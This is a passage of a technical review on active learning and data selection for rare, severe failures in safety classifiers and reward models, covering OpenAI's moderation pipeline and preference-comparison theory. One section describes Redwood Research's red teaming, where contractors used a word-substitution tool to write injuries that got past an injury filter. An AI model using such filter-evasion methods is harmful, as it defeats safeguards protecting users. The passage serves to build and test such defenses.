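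Hartford and colleagues automate the search with a single example. Their task is to tell apart the meanings of a word such as "bass", which online usually refers to music and only occasionally to a fish. A dictionary supplies one example sentence for each meaning. The program turns each use of the word into a vector with a language model, then samples uses close to the dictionary's example until it finds one with the same meaning. It then switches to uncertainty sampling. In tests on 21 words from Reddit comments, with one rare use per 200 common ones and 100 labels, the method was 11% more accurate than random sampling and 5% more accurate than standard active learning. It helped significantly for about two thirds of the words and made no significant difference for the rest. The gains were smaller at the most extreme skews, where even a good example sentence often wasn't enough to find another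 use with the rare meaning.

The program also stops searching for a meaning once it has good evidence that the meaning is rarer than a set threshold. This is sensible for an obsolete sense of "bass" that refers to a fibrous material. For harmful failures, a threshold based only on frequency could end the search for the cases that matter most, so the developer would need to lower the threshold in proportion to severity.

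A search of the pool can also start from labeled examples. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) proposes a method that, in each round, picks varied labeled examples from every class and retrieves their nearest neighbors in the pool. It then uses a standard score to choose from this smaller pool, which can hold as few as 1,000 examples. On four text-classification tasks, the method found more rare examples than the alternatives. Lesci and Vlachos prefer it to human search, which they say costs significantly more and depends on finding useful keywords. But the method needs at least one labeled example of the rare class to start.

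Written descriptions may be able to replace labeled examples. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a pretrained model to place images and text in a common feature space. People and language models write descriptions of ads that would violate a policy, and the system compares images with these descriptions, so it does not need a large labeled training set.

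*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the predictions of a large pretrained model with those of a small model in training. The paper reports that this saves over half of the labels that the best competing method needs. The benefit depends on how accurate the pretrained model already is on the task. On a skewed set of photographs, with 10% of the pool labeled, the combined method labeled the pool with 89% accuracy (averaged over classes), compared with 41% for the best standard selection score. The pretrained model alone reached 92%. On skewed news articles, the pretrained model alone reached only 6%, and the combined method reached 70%, about the same as the better standard selection scores.

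Their formula multiplies an example's uncertainty by the relative size of the class that the pretrained model assigns it to. As a side effect, examples assigned to a rare class get lower scores and are more likely to enter training with the pretrained model's label, without a person checking them. This saves labeling work, but if the rare class is dangerous, those are probably the examples a person should check.

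### Finding the part of a class that the search missed

Examples and descriptions cover only the part of a class that somebody thought of. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) mentions a search for news coverage of contraception. Articles containing the phrase "birth control" lean heavily toward Catholic perspectives, even though the phrase seems like a precise keyword.

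They tested whether active learning can correct this kind of bias. In their main experiment, the target was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. The starting set had 100 comments, and all 50 examples of hate speech in it were about Muslims. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments in ten rounds, and the researchers measured how much hate speech against the other religions the final classifier detected. They also ran an easier test with news articles, where the starting set contained world news and left out sports, the other half of a target class that made up 1% of the data. The results are averages over 25 runs:

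| Selection method | Hate speech, omitted groups | Hate speech, group in the starting set | News, omitted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 56% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Approximate information gain | 9% | 23% | 87% |
| Diverse gradients | 10% | 22% | 91% |
| Coverage of the feature space | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 91% |

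Silcock and Löwe provide some of the most direct evidence on whether information-based selection passes over rare groups. On the hate speech data, the approximation of Houlsby and colleagues' information gain led to about half the detection rate of random sampling for the omitted groups, and the gradient method of Ash and colleagues did about equally badly. On the news articles, every score did far better than random sampling, apparently because sports articles are easy to recognize once the classifier has seen a few. Silcock and Löwe suspect that the difference depends on how well the classifier can separate the target class at all, but they say two datasets are too few to establish this.

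Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then selects those that look least like the labeled set. It does not use the main classifier's predicted probabilities, so it can still select comments that the main classifier confidently misclassifies. This can't fully explain its advantage, because the coverage method also ignores those probabilities and did no better than random sampling. The researchers could not explain the difference. The standard summary measure, which combines precision and recall, was 0.16 for discriminative active learning and 0.13 for random sampling, so it hardly reflected the gap between 55% and 17%. The problem is also far from solved, because fewer than one in five of the comments each classifier flagged were in the target class.

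Counting labels would have been misleading here too. Uncertainty sampling selected about 27 hateful comments about the omitted groups, more than three times the approximately eight that 1,000 random comments would contain. The resulting classifier was still much worse at detecting hate speech against those groups, partly because it flagged very few comments of any kind, including only 10% of the hate speech about Muslims.

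### An injury filter trained on written failures

All these selection methods need a pool that contains the failure. Some classifier developers have enough live traffic for that, as OpenAI did for its moderation system, but people can also make up failures that no pool contains. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find a model's "unknown unknowns", the mistakes it makes with high confidence, and paid them more when the model's error was larger.

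*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to make a language model continue stories without injuring any characters. Redwood trained a classifier to filter the model's suggestions, and defined a "catastrophic failure" as an injury that the filter let through. The first version learned from about 166,000 labeled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote injuries that received a low injury score, and another language model paraphrased many of these. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Redwood retrained the classifier after each round, replacing some of the original excerpts with the new failures to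 keep the number of training examples the same.

To test the filter on ordinary data, the researchers collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final filters each missed two of the injuries. Both rejected anything with an injury score above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

The other test measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure:

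| | Original filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two filters don't overlap in either row, although the last figure is imprecise, with an interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

The two tests don't contradict each other. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the first test could not have shown whether the rate had halved or doubled. Finding those two misses took 100,033 excerpts, each labeled at least twice. Ziegler and colleagues list the cost of measuring such low rates by random sampling as a problem for future work. Importance sampling is one way to reduce that cost. The second test is more sensitive, but it covers only failures that contractors think of and doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

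Redwood's later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), is more critical. Daniel Ziegler (dmz) writes in it that the training had not reduced the rate of random failures and that the project fell well short of its goal. He suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize features typical of the contractors' examples. Many contractors kept reusing simple tricks, and Redwood updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tool. Ziegler doesn't think this proves the approach fails, since other choices in training might have worked better.

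Extreme failures also remained. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a member of the team wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The contractors' examples were mostly much milder. In one, a character implies that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Redwood had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to write injuries that barely counted. Like the automatic scores, the instructions rewarded error regardless of severity. dmz concludes that Redwood would have had a better chance of eliminating the worst failures if it had rewarded contractors for writing the most extreme injuries they could get past the filter.

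## OpenAI's moderation classifier and its rarest categories

Redwood had to pay people to write examples of the injuries its filter missed, whereas OpenAI could search live traffic. Most kinds of harmful text were very rare in that traffic. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how OpenAI used active learning to collect enough of this rare text to train a moderation classifier. Their results are the strongest evidence that active selection can favor rare harmful content, but only part of their method uses an information score.

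The classifier gives each text eight scores. Five are for broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for the most severe subcategories, which are sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence.

### The selection pipeline

Each round started with a large random sample of production data. OpenAI masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the classifier. Three streams then selected texts in parallel:

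1. The first stream picked texts at random, to keep part of the training data representative of real traffic.
2. For each category, the second picked at random among texts with a score above a threshold.
3. The third used uncertainty sampling and picked texts with a score close to 0.5 for a category.

OpenAI then pooled these texts and reweighted them by metadata in proportion to the square root of the sample count, so a source with 100 times as many texts as another gets only 10 times the weight. The developers also changed the mix of streams over time, depending on which categories they most wanted to improve.

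To test the pipeline, Markov and colleagues trained one model with it and another with purely random selection. Both started from 6,000 labeled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts, and about 2,000 of them went to labelers and then into the training set. The last column below converts the shares into approximate counts:

| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Multiplier | Texts per round, active |
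|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 511 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 62 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 198 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 37 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 48 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 13 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 85 |

About 40% of the actively selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The model trained on the actively selected texts also improved more in every category. Improvement was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how many harmful texts a classifier finds and how many false alarms it raises. For rare categories, the improvement was up to tenfold.

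So none of the eight categories got fewer labels than random sampling would have given it. But the pipeline still found only 13 texts per round in the rarest category, threatening texts, or about 40 after three rounds. At a rate of 0.03%, the 500,000 texts scored in each round would have contained about 150 of them, so the pipeline found roughly 9%.

The multiplier of 22 is also imprecise. If the shares cover all 6,000 or so labels that each method used, random selection yielded only about two threatening texts, and the true multiplier could be from about 5 to more than 100. The performance scores may be imprecise for the same reason, since the validation set had about 5,500 production texts and a random set of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats.

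The multipliers don't correspond to severity. Sexual content involving minors had the lowest multiplier of the eight, while sexual content as a whole took up a quarter of the budget. The experiment didn't measure whether 48 labels per round were enough for the category involving minors.

### Two streams that could each explain the result

Markov and colleagues did not test removing one stream at a time, so it is unclear which stream raised the shares. They describe their strategy as quite simple and leave a comparison of strategies to future work.

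The threshold stream doesn't use an information score. It can pick a text that the model gives a 99% probability of being harmful, which uncertainty sampling would rank near the bottom. It could also have produced large multipliers on its own. If half of the texts above the threshold were harmful, the share of harmful text in the stream would be about 15 times that in ordinary traffic.

Uncertainty sampling can have a similar effect. When a classifier's probabilities are accurate, about half of the texts it scores at 0.5 are harmful, even if only 1% of the pool is. Hartford and colleagues call this a class-balancing effect and say it occurs when the classes are moderately skewed. The web advertising experiments showed that it can disappear when the skew is extreme.

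The strength of the effect probably depends on how well the classifier already recognizes the rare class. In Silcock and Löwe's experiments, uncertainty sampling raised the share of the target class from about 1% of the pool to 22% of the selected texts for news, but only to 7% for hate speech. Of the unlabeled texts that the classifier assigned to the target class, 50 to 60% belonged there for news, compared with only around 10% for hate speech.

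Only the random stream can include a threat that the classifier confidently takes for harmless text, because the other two streams depend on the classifier's own scores. Even if all 2,000 texts in a round were chosen at random, they would include fewer than one threatening text on average, counting both those the classifier recognizes and those it misses.

OpenAI's checks on its labelers had a similar gap. For each category, auditors reviewed ten texts that labelers had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored as more likely harmful than not. This is much better than auditing at random, because labelers and auditors would agree on nearly all of the harmless texts. But it can't reveal harmful text that the labeler marked as harmless and the model scored as probably harmless. OpenAI staff also looked for weaknesses in each new model before its release, without relying on the scores.

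### Severity by hand and text from GPT-3

The developers accounted for severity by giving the three most severe subcategories their own outputs. In random traffic, threats made up about a sixth of hateful texts. If the classifier had produced only one score for hate, the pipeline would not have favored a call for violence over an insulting stereotype on the basis of severity. A separate output gives threats their own threshold and uncertain cases. Within the subcategory, however, a vague threat counts as much as a detailed one.

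Some subcategories still had very few harmful examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, the developers put existing examples into a prompt, had a language model write more, and sent these to labelers. They had already used GPT-3 to create the first training data on self-harm and graphic violence, because public datasets for these were hard to find. One prompt template specified the narrator, the date of the event and the kind of text, and included an instruction to avoid the phrase "self-harm".

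The generated examples improved performance noticeably when people labeled them. Performance got worse when the developers instead took the labels from the prompts and added twice as much generated text as they had labeled data.

Production texts helped more than synthetic ones. In a separate experiment, a model trained on about 90,000 public texts and 69,000 synthetic ones scored 0.09 for self-harm and 0.57 for threatening hate, where 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labeled production texts raised the scores to 0.62 and 0.85. This isn't an entirely fair test of synthetic data, because the developers wrote the synthetic texts mainly to stop the classifier from treating the names of demographic groups as hateful.

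In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) use active learning to decide which examples a language model should imitate. They divide about 11,000 Reddit posts into clusters. In each round, a person labels the posts in each cluster that a classifier is least sure about, and GPT-3.5 writes five variations of every labeled post. Each variation gets the same label as the original post, and the classifier trains on all of them.

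The rarest of the six classes was non-medical emergencies, such as fires and crimes, which made up about 3% of the test posts. Each selection method produced 600 training examples. The clustering method's set contained 30 examples of this class, compared with 24 for uncertainty sampling without clusters, 12 for random sampling, and none for a rule that covers the feature space. These counts include variations of the selected posts, so the clustering method found five distinct emergency posts and random sampling found two.

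With the best-performing classifier, the clustering method scored 71.5 on a measure that weights all classes equally, compared with 68.2 for uncertainty sampling and 66.0 for random sampling. Five posts are too few for a general claim about emergencies, though the clustering method also had the most even spread across all six classes.

A variation can also fit its label less well than the original. In one published example, the original post is a question about where to get antidote pens for nerve agents, and a variation is a question about how to get an EpiPen for severe allergies. Both count as emergencies, but the second looks more like a medical question.

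### Why pretrained models pick out rare attributes

OpenAI's classifier started from a GPT model pretrained on a large body of text, which may have helped with selection. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that uncertainty sampling favored rare kinds of examples when the model was pretrained. Uncertainty sampling gave no benefit, or even did harm, when the same kind of network started from random parameters.

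One of their tests used edited photographs of land birds and water birds. In 95% of the training pool, the background matched the bird, so a model could classify most images correctly from the background alone. With a pretrained model, uncertainty sampling selected a much higher proportion of mismatched images than the pool contained. Final accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than with random sampling on mismatched images, and 11 points higher overall. Uncertainty sampling matched random sampling's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels.

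The method also worked for attributes that nobody had labeled. On Amazon reviews, the model selected more reviews from rare product categories, even though it had no information about the categories. Accuracy rose only slightly, by 1 point on average and 2.5 points at the 10th percentile of reviewers.

To investigate the cause, Tamkin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The classifier separated the four combinations of bird and background far better when the network was pretrained. This resembles the favorable case in the three-group pool, where the dangerous group had its own direction in the feature space. The researchers present this separability as a possible mechanism, but the evidence is only a correlation because they didn't change separability on its own to see whether selection changed too.

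The advantage of uncertainty sampling grew as mismatched images fell from 50% of the pool to 5%. But 5% is more than 150 times the rate of threatening hate in OpenAI's random sample. Uncertainty sampling also needs pretraining that suits the task. On tissue images with tumors and on satellite photographs, which differ greatly from the images used in pretraining, it did no better than random sampling and sometimes worse.

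Silcock and Löwe also used a pretrained language model, but uncertainty sampling did badly on their hate speech data. The two findings may be compatible. A land bird on water gives the model conflicting signals, which makes it uncertain. A hateful comment about a group missing from the starting set may contain nothing that the classifier associates with the target class, so the classifier would confidently reject it. This is how Silcock and Löwe explain their result.

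### Safety classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Google still uses active learning to find unsafe ads. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method in which a language model first labels ads from a written description, for example of clickbait. The system clusters the "clickbait" and "benign" ads separately and finds where the clusters overlap. It then picks out pairs of very similar ads with different labels from the overlapping clusters and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it chooses those that cover more of the feature space.

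Clickbait makes up less than 1% of Google's ad traffic, but about 40% of the examples in the final training sets of two experiments were positive. The larger of two models agreed with experts more after training on a few hundred expert labels than after training on 100,000 labels from crowd workers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with experts rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The smaller model's agreement hardly changed.

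These results don't isolate the effect of selection, because the labelers also changed. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41. And if the first model labels a whole cluster of harmful ads as benign, that cluster may never overlap with a "clickbait" cluster, so the experts wouldn't see it.

Google used a method similar to the threshold stream for its image classifier, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). It scored the captions of web images with a text classifier, kept the images with a violation probability above 0.1, and drew 120,000 of them at random. It then added generated images designed to make the previous model fail, with a much larger model as the judge. This second step can find the previous model's confident errors if the larger model doesn't make the same ones.

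Raising the share of harmful examples also changes how strict a classifier is. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares training sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts to sets with twice as many safe ones. Training on more safe texts made the model more permissive, and the developers used this effect to find "controversial" texts near the boundary. OpenAI's increase from 3.4% to 40% harmful examples probably had a similar side effect, making its classifier flag more texts.

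Some newer systems can start with few or no examples of a rare harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy and decides whether a text violates it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when developers don't have enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better.

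Other developers plan what their training set will contain. *Shieldstral* (2026) reuses each harmful text with several questions. A text that promotes violence becomes a positive example for a question about violence and a negative one for questions about harms it doesn't contain. This gives a rare category plenty of negative examples, but positive ones still require texts that contain the rare harm. To train NVIDIA's moderation model, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) combines human-labeled and public data with synthetic examples of harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for people to produce.

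*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its developers trained a classifier for user prompts on data generated from a written set of rules with 2,940 subcategories, a method Anthropic had used for its own classifiers. Each subcategory has a target number of examples, and the developers add more where there are too few. Every harmful subcategory also has harmless counterparts that use the same vocabulary, so that the model learns to recognize intent. The developers again set severity by hand, this time with four risk tiers. For chemical weapons and child sexual abuse, the top tier allows only a narrow range of harmless uses. The tiers also affect the mix of training data.

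With this design, the number of training examples for a harm now depends on whether somebody has written a subcategory for it, rather than on how often it appears in traffic or how uncertain a model is about it. The developers use continuous red teaming to supply new adversarial examples, including attacks on AI agents.

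## Choosing preference comparisons by log-determinant

Moderation classifiers learn from texts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. To improve a chatbot's own answers, developers usually collect comparisons instead. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A developer can fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model scores each response, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring ones.

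Many methods for choosing which pairs people should compare use the log-determinant. The best argument against the claim that this rule neglects rare but severe failures is a theorem from 1960, whose guarantee doesn't depend on how common an input is.

### The information in one comparison

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response 1 depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

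$$p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, so comparisons can only measure differences in reward.

Suppose the reward is linear, $r = \theta \cdot \varphi$, where $\varphi$ holds the features of a prompt and response, typically from a language model's last layer. Then $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot d)$ with $d = \varphi_1 - \varphi_2$, which is logistic regression again, with the difference in features as the input.

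Let $y$ be 1 if the person prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $(y-p)\,d$. The Fisher information of the comparison is the average outer product of this gradient with itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2\right] d\,d^\top = p(1-p)\, d\,d^\top$$

The last step holds because the average of $(y-p)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no label. A comparison is therefore informative if the outcome is uncertain and the two responses have very different features. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is.

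### Greedy selection

Greedy log-determinant selection works as it does for single examples, with $d$ in place of $\varphi$. At each step the program takes the pair with the largest gain,

$$\log\left(1 + p(1-p)\, d^\top A^{-1} d\right),$$

where $A$ is the information matrix of the prior and the comparisons chosen so far. The term $d^\top A^{-1} d$ is the model's variance for the reward gap between the two responses. So the program always picks the pair with the largest variance, after scaling each variance by $p(1-p)$.

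Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour use a version without the factor $p(1-p)$ in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their program collects a batch of pairs, then greedily selects pairs to compare until the determinant is as large as it would be if people had compared every pair once. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the task's own reward, this method needed far fewer comparisons than labeling every pair and performed at least as well.

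Shen and colleagues replace the step-by-step search with an approximation. They calculate how much the determinant for the whole candidate set would fall if a pair had slightly less weight, and label the pairs with the largest effect. A pair has a large effect if few other candidates cover its direction. In the three-group pool with separate directions, this approximation would put all 30 labels in the dangerous group C, because C has the fewest prompts.

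### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

The exact log-determinant rule gave each of the three groups 10 labels, which was also the split with the smallest worst-case variance. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this is no coincidence. Let $Z$ be a set of vectors that span $k$ dimensions, and let a design $\lambda$ give each $z$ in $Z$ a share $\lambda_z$ of the labels. Write

$$M(\lambda) = \sum_{z \in Z} \lambda_z\, z z^\top$$

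With $N$ labels and a noise variance of 1, the variance of the prediction at $z$ is $z^\top M^{-1} z / N$. According to the theorem, a design maximizes $\log\det M(\lambda)$ exactly when it minimizes the largest of these variances, and at the optimum

$$\max_{z \in Z}\; z^\top M(\lambda)^{-1} z = k$$

The proof starts from the average of $z^\top M^{-1} z$ over the labels in a design. This average is always $k$, so the maximum can't be smaller than $k$. Moving a little of the budget toward a point $z$ changes the log-determinant at a rate of $z^\top M^{-1} z - k$. At the log-determinant optimum, no such move increases the log-determinant, so $z^\top M^{-1} z$ is at most $k$ at every point.

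The number of prompts that a point in $Z$ represents does not affect the maximum. With 50 feature directions and 10,000 labels, for example, no prediction has a variance above 1/200, which is as precise as giving each direction 200 labels of its own. If a dangerous kind of prompt made up one in 100,000, random sampling with the same number of labels would give it 0.1 labels on average.

### What the guarantee leaves out

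The theorem assumes a correct linear model. It bounds the variance, but not the error that remains when no value of $\theta$ fits people's preferences. The method also can't distinguish inputs that have the same features, as when C looked like A. Real reward models are deep networks whose features can change with retraining. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers haven't fully studied the quality of the local approximations behind these methods. Shen and colleagues suspect that the rule works well on language models because the models' features are already close to linear for this purpose.

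The number of directions also matters. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. If a reward model used all of them, 10,000 labels would average fewer than three per direction. The theorem also allows a design to label the same point any number of times, but a rare direction might contain only one pair, which people would have to judge repeatedly.

The guarantee covers only the candidate set. In each round of their experiments, Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts at random from 40,000 and form pairs from ten responses to each. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in a round, so random sampling usually excludes it before the log-determinant is applied. Rare responses can be missed too. If a model gives a lethal answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, ten samples will include that answer 0.1% of the time.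 The theory in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) has a related, explicit requirement that the candidates for each prompt differ along every direction that could be learned from comparisons, which ten near-copies of a safe answer would not meet.

Finally, the theorem gives equal weight to all prediction errors of the same size. An error of 1 in the reward gap between two poems counts as much as an error of 1 in the gap between a safe dose and a fatal one.

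### A catastrophic answer against a good one

If a reward model gives a probability of $p = 0.99$ that people will prefer the good answer to the catastrophic one, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099. For a near tie, it is about 0.25, roughly 25 times as much. If the answers' features are equally far apart in both pairs, the comparison with the catastrophic answer therefore looks almost uninformative.

The theorem does not rule this out, because for comparisons it applies to $d$ multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It therefore bounds $p(1-p)$ times the variance of the reward gap, and the variance itself may be 25 times as large for the 99% pair as for the near tie. The theorem also leaves out the prior, which matters a great deal when labels are scarce. With a prior variance of 1 and feature differences of length 1, the greedy rule would label about 97 near ties in every other direction before its first 99% pair.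 With 4,096 directions, that is about 400,000 labels.

A larger feature difference $d$ can make up for a small $p(1-p)$. Information grows with the square of $d$'s length, so making $d$ five times as long offsets a 25-fold drop in $p(1-p)$. If two responses differ only along the direction that the reward measures, $d$ lengthens in proportion to the reward gap $g$, and the information is proportional to $g^2 p(1-p)$. This is zero for an exact tie and peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where $p$ is 92%. It falls to about half of the peak when $p$ is 99%, and to 2% of the peak when $p$ is 99.99%. A comparison with a bad answer can therefore be informative, though probably not if the answer is extremely bad.

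As with the yes-or-no labels earlier, the low score is right if the model's 99% prediction is accurate, but not if the model confidently ranks the lethal answer first.

The variance term partly protects against such confident errors. If the confidence is extrapolated from other kinds of prompts, the variance may be large enough to offset the factor of 25. But if the dangerous pair lies along a direction that ordinary prompts have already covered, the variance is also small, and the score does not reveal the error.

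Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine confidence and variance differently. They build a confidence interval around each reward gap and score the pair by

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

An estimated gap of 4.6 with a half-width of 6 scores 1.4, and a near tie with a half-width of 1 scores about 1, so the rule would first choose the pair with the large but poorly tested estimated gap. Once a pair's interval no longer includes zero, its order is settled, and the rule moves on to unsettled pairs. Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels compared with shrinking the widest interval. In their example, $k$ separate directions all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their rule needs about $k + 1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and shrinking the widest interval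 needs about $k/\varepsilon^2$.

Knowing the order isn't always enough, because the size of the gap affects how the language model behaves after training. Developers usually maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy (the trained model's distribution over responses) is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

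where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the starting model gives one lethal answer for every 1,000 good ones. A reward gap of 4.6 reduces this to one in about 99,000, and a gap of 9.2 to one in about 10 million. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but one leads to a hundred times as many lethal answers.

More comparisons of the same pair may not fix this. A gap of 9.2 means people pick the lethal answer once in 10,000 comparisons. If annotators click the wrong response 1% of the time, the estimated gap for that pair will settle near 4.6, however harmful the answer is. The gap measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how severe the failure is. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 99% prefer a safe dose to a fatal one, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same gap.

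### Experiments with reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels in place of human annotators. They measured how well each new reward model ranked 500 responses to a test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The log-determinant rule and a variant that accounts for earlier labels did best and were the most stable. A rule that picks the pair with the largest predicted gap did worse, as did one that ignores $p(1-p)$ and maximizes the determinant of the feature differences alone. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

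Zhao and Jun also used Anthropic's data, with fixed features from a small Gemma model and 50 comparisons per batch. The log-determinant rule did well early on but improved little after that, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. Their own rule gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs over 50 runs. When each reward model chose the best of eight responses, their rule's advantage over the log-determinant rule was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

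### Choosing pairs for their effect on the final policy

A more accurate reward model isn't the final aim. Han and colleagues ask which pairs lead to the best trained policy. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the policy's expected shortfall from the optimum, after $n$ comparisons, is proportional to

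$$\frac{1}{n}\, \mathrm{tr}\left(I\, \Sigma^{-1}\right)$$

up to constants, under assumptions about the model and the candidate pairs. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes which directions the chosen pairs cover, and it leaves out $p(1-p)$, so the criterion does not penalize a clear winner. The matrix $I$ describes how much each direction affects the policy's output, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses.

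That average makes the selection depend on frequency again. If each group of prompts has its own direction and a frequency $f$, the best design gives each group a share of labels proportional to $\sqrt{f}$. In the three-group pool, C would get about 0.7 labels out of 30, compared with 0.03 under random sampling and 10 under the log-determinant. A direction that matters only for responses the policy hardly ever gives also has little weight.

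In a synthetic test with 12 features, the criterion reduced the shortfall by 4 to 44% compared with Dope, an earlier optimal-design method. Han and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4.1 picked the model's responses more often when the criterion had chosen the half than when the half was arbitrary. Because the baseline was an arbitrary half, the test doesn't show whether the criterion beats the log-determinant on real text.

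Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, provide the clearest evidence that the size of the gap matters. For each prompt they collected responses from 30 language models, selected a pair by one of several rules, and had a large language model judge it. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

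| How the rule picks a pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Largest gap in random draws from the model's estimates | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain preference produced a worse policy than random selection did. The reward model was 0.019 better, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues regard as significant. Like the log-determinant, this rule tends to avoid pairs with a clear winner, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens toward 0 and 1. The two rules that select for large gaps produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. Random selection did much better under two other training algorithms, but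 only with large datasets.

Selecting pairs with large predicted gaps might also help find confident errors. A pair that the reward model confidently ranks in the wrong order has a large predicted gap, so this rule could select it for annotation, whereas the log-determinant gives it a lower score. Melikidze and colleagues did not test this.

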